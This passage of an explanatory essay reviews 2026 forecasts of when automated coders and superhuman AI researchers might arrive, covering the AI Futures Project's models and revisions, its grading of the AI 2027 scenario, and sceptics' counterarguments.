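2. Convert effective compute into a capability score. Each tenfold increase adds the same number of points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.
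3. Estimate the score at which an *automated coder* arrives. This is an AI that a leading company would keep even if the price were losing all its human software engineers.
4. Add AI's growing contribution to research, including its "research taste", or skill at choosing which experiments to run. This makes effective compute grow faster.
5. Run the model forward to later milestones.

One later milestone is the *superhuman AI researcher*, reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. Another is *top-expert-dominating AI*, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is close to what people usually mean by AGI.

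The third step originally used METR's time horizon. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it is unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August 2026 they added two other ways to set the threshold, one that projects AI companies' revenue and one that projects *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

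The uplift method, which they prefer, assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore had to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

All of these inputs are uncertain. Kokotajlo thought present uplift might be as low as 1.04, based on METR's experiment with programmers. Starting from a gain of 0.04 instead of 1 delays the date to spring 2030. His evidence for rapid growth came mainly from surveys at Anthropic, where reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the AI Futures Project notes in a footnote that the first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a later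 survey, so part of the rise may come from comparing different people and different kinds of average.

The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat reassuring. The methods are not fully independent, though, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. The project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views.

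They also adjust the results by judgement. Eli Lifland pushes his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He did the same in 2025, when an earlier model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone and he said 2030. Brendan Halstead lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%.

### Four forecasts in a year

The project has revised its forecasts several times since December 2025.

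| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's 50% date | Lifland's 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had. It attributes much of the change to lower expectations of how much AI would speed up research before then.

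By April, both forecasters had moved their dates earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that METR's new tasks and newer models pointed to a faster trend. Kokotajlo shortened his doubling-time estimate from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, based on his favorable impression of Opus 4.6 rather than a measurement. At his new doubling time, that cut moves his forecast about six months earlier.

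The August update changed the method more than the dates. The AI Futures Project also clarified that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. A pause or new regulation could therefore delay the milestones without showing the forecasts were wrong.

Some news reports gave a much later date. tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, a Croatian article based on a Guardian report, says that the project moved its forecast for superintelligence to about 2034. That date refers to the December model. The project corrected such reports in January. Longterm Wiki summarises the correction as showing gradual changes in the forecasters' dates, not a dramatic retreat. All later updates have moved the dates earlier.

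### Kokotajlo's remark about 2027

The November revision was the largest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo was announcing this update when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 "after all".

Mother Jones quoted that remark without the sentences that explain it. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reproduces a longer version, in which Kokotajlo says most of the post analyses METR's report on Anthropic. He adds that if METR is right, AI is speeding up research to a degree that puts it five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. His remark sounds more certain than the probabilities in the post.

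If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in METR's 1.9-fold estimate, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, the probability of an effect that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of forecasting from the new figure and other data:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
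| Projecting research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Projecting the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Projecting how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Projecting how much research speeds up per capability point | July or December 2027 |
| Running the full model, keeping only runs that show a 1.7-fold effect in November 2026 | February 2027 |

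The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears because they rely heavily on data from one company. If Anthropic's pace had risen only 1.3-fold, which METR would not find surprising, AI's contribution would be about 1.24 instead of 1.7. OpenAI's figures imply an even smaller acceleration.

The earliest date in the table comes from the least reliable method. It keeps only the runs that match the new figure, which are a small and unusual part of the model's results. The model gave such a low probability to what METR found that its structure may be wrong, and the selected runs have the same structure. Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach strong conclusions about what went wrong. One possible cause is the assumption behind the December delay, that AI would do little to speed up research before it could fully automate coding.

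Others who accept much of the evidence have shifted their forecasts less. The blogger thezvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. Erdil gives the early date considerable weight even though his 50% date for full automation is 2040.

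### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might develop. In the scenario, coding agents speed up AI research during 2027 and lead to superintelligence by early 2028, according to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving were later. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's 50% date when they began writing.

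A detailed scenario can be graded early, because many of its predictions concern the first year or two. The project compares the change in each measure with the change the scenario predicted by the same date. It found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. In August 2026 it raised the figure to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them.

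The project's dates imply that the scenario takes about 20 months from its publication in April 2025 to reach an automated coder. At 75% of that speed, it would take 27 months, until mid-2027, and at 60% it would take 33 months, until early 2028.

The improvement from 65% is hard to interpret because the project does its own grading and removed some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power before the August assessment. Some of the rise may therefore reflect the change in the set of predictions. The scenario also predicted that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently has not happened. The largest error was about public attention to AI, which rose much less than predicted on the survey question the project had chosen, but this is weak evidence about how fast the technology is advancing.

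In August, AI's effect on the speed of research also lagged further behind the scenario than most other measures did. Three months later, the project estimated that it was five months ahead of the scenario. The technology probably did not change that much in that time. The new estimate came from METR's access to Anthropic's internal data, so the change in the estimate mostly reflects how poorly people outside the companies could measure the effect.

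### Reasons to expect slower progress

Toby Ord, who argued that the first human-level systems might be very expensive to run, also expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027 as growth in computing becomes harder to sustain. *METR Time Horizons* makes a related argument about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever worked. When reinforcement learning used a tiny part of a company's computing budget, the company could increase that part much faster than the whole budget. Once it takes up a sizeable share, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does. The post therefore forecast that growth in the time horizon would return to a slower trend in 2026 or 2027.

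That slowdown had not clearly appeared by November 2026. Some abilities were still improving exponentially on METR's new tasks, and Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. Ord's forecast is mainly about later years, so it could still prove correct. If half of the present trend comes from growth in computing and that growth stopped, a four-month doubling time would become eight months. Going from 12 hours to 167 would then take two and a half years instead of 15 months.

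The AI researchers Andrej Karpathy and Yann LeCun think current systems lack abilities that a human-level machine needs. In late 2025 Karpathy said AGI was about a decade away, partly because agents could not keep learning from their work. LeCun doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that a machine must predict what happens in the physical world and plan its actions accordingly.

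If the proofs hold up, the mathematical results of 2026 weaken any claim that language models can only repeat what people already know. They are much weaker evidence against Karpathy's and LeCun's objections, because a model can prove a theorem without remembering last week's work or knowing how to handle a wet plate. Erdil expects AI systems in 2027 to control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If they do, LeCun's objection will look weaker.

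Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that deep learning systems are too unreliable. According to tportal, he called *AI 2027* a work of fiction. The results of 2026 partly support his argument about reliability, since OpenAI's agents do some kinds of research work far less reliably than others.

Unreliability may be a delay rather than a permanent limit. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, and expects the same at higher success rates. If Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is 16 hours and its 80% horizon is 3.1 hours, the 80% horizon is about nine months behind at a four-month doubling time. Extending the same curve to 99% success gives a horizon of four minutes, about two and a half years behind the 50% horizon. This last figure is only an illustration, because METR would need many more tasks to measure a 99% horizon and does not publish one. But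 it shows how a model that impresses researchers who can check its work could still be useless to an employer who can't.

### Comparison with the extrapolations of 2000

Bostrom and Moravec extrapolated computer speed, which was easy to measure but left out software. A time horizon depends on both hardware and software. A model that lacks an important ability should fail at tasks that need it, but a test can only show this if it includes such tasks. METR's original set had few tasks that required judgement and none that took months, so it could not have revealed many of the weaknesses Karpathy describes.

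Older forecasts based their threshold for human-level AI on the brain. Bostrom's low and high estimates differed by a factor of a thousand, or about ten doublings, which amounted to 15 years at 18 months per doubling. Cotra's biological anchors also took their thresholds from biology, though she projected training compute instead of computer speed. Forecasters who use time horizons have to guess how long a task an AI must complete before it can replace a worker. A working month and three working years differ by a factor of 36, or just over five doublings, which amounts to only 21 months if the horizon doubles every four months. The newer forecasts are therefore less sensitive to the choice of threshold, as long as that rate of doubling continues.

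But the old threshold had the advantage that human brains exist, so some finite amount of computing must be enough to do what they do, if a computer can do it at all. Nobody has a similar reason to think that any particular time horizon on METR's tasks is enough to replace a programmer. A model could pass Kokotajlo's one-year mark, just as Summit passed Bostrom's high estimate in 2018, and its developer could still have work that only people can do.
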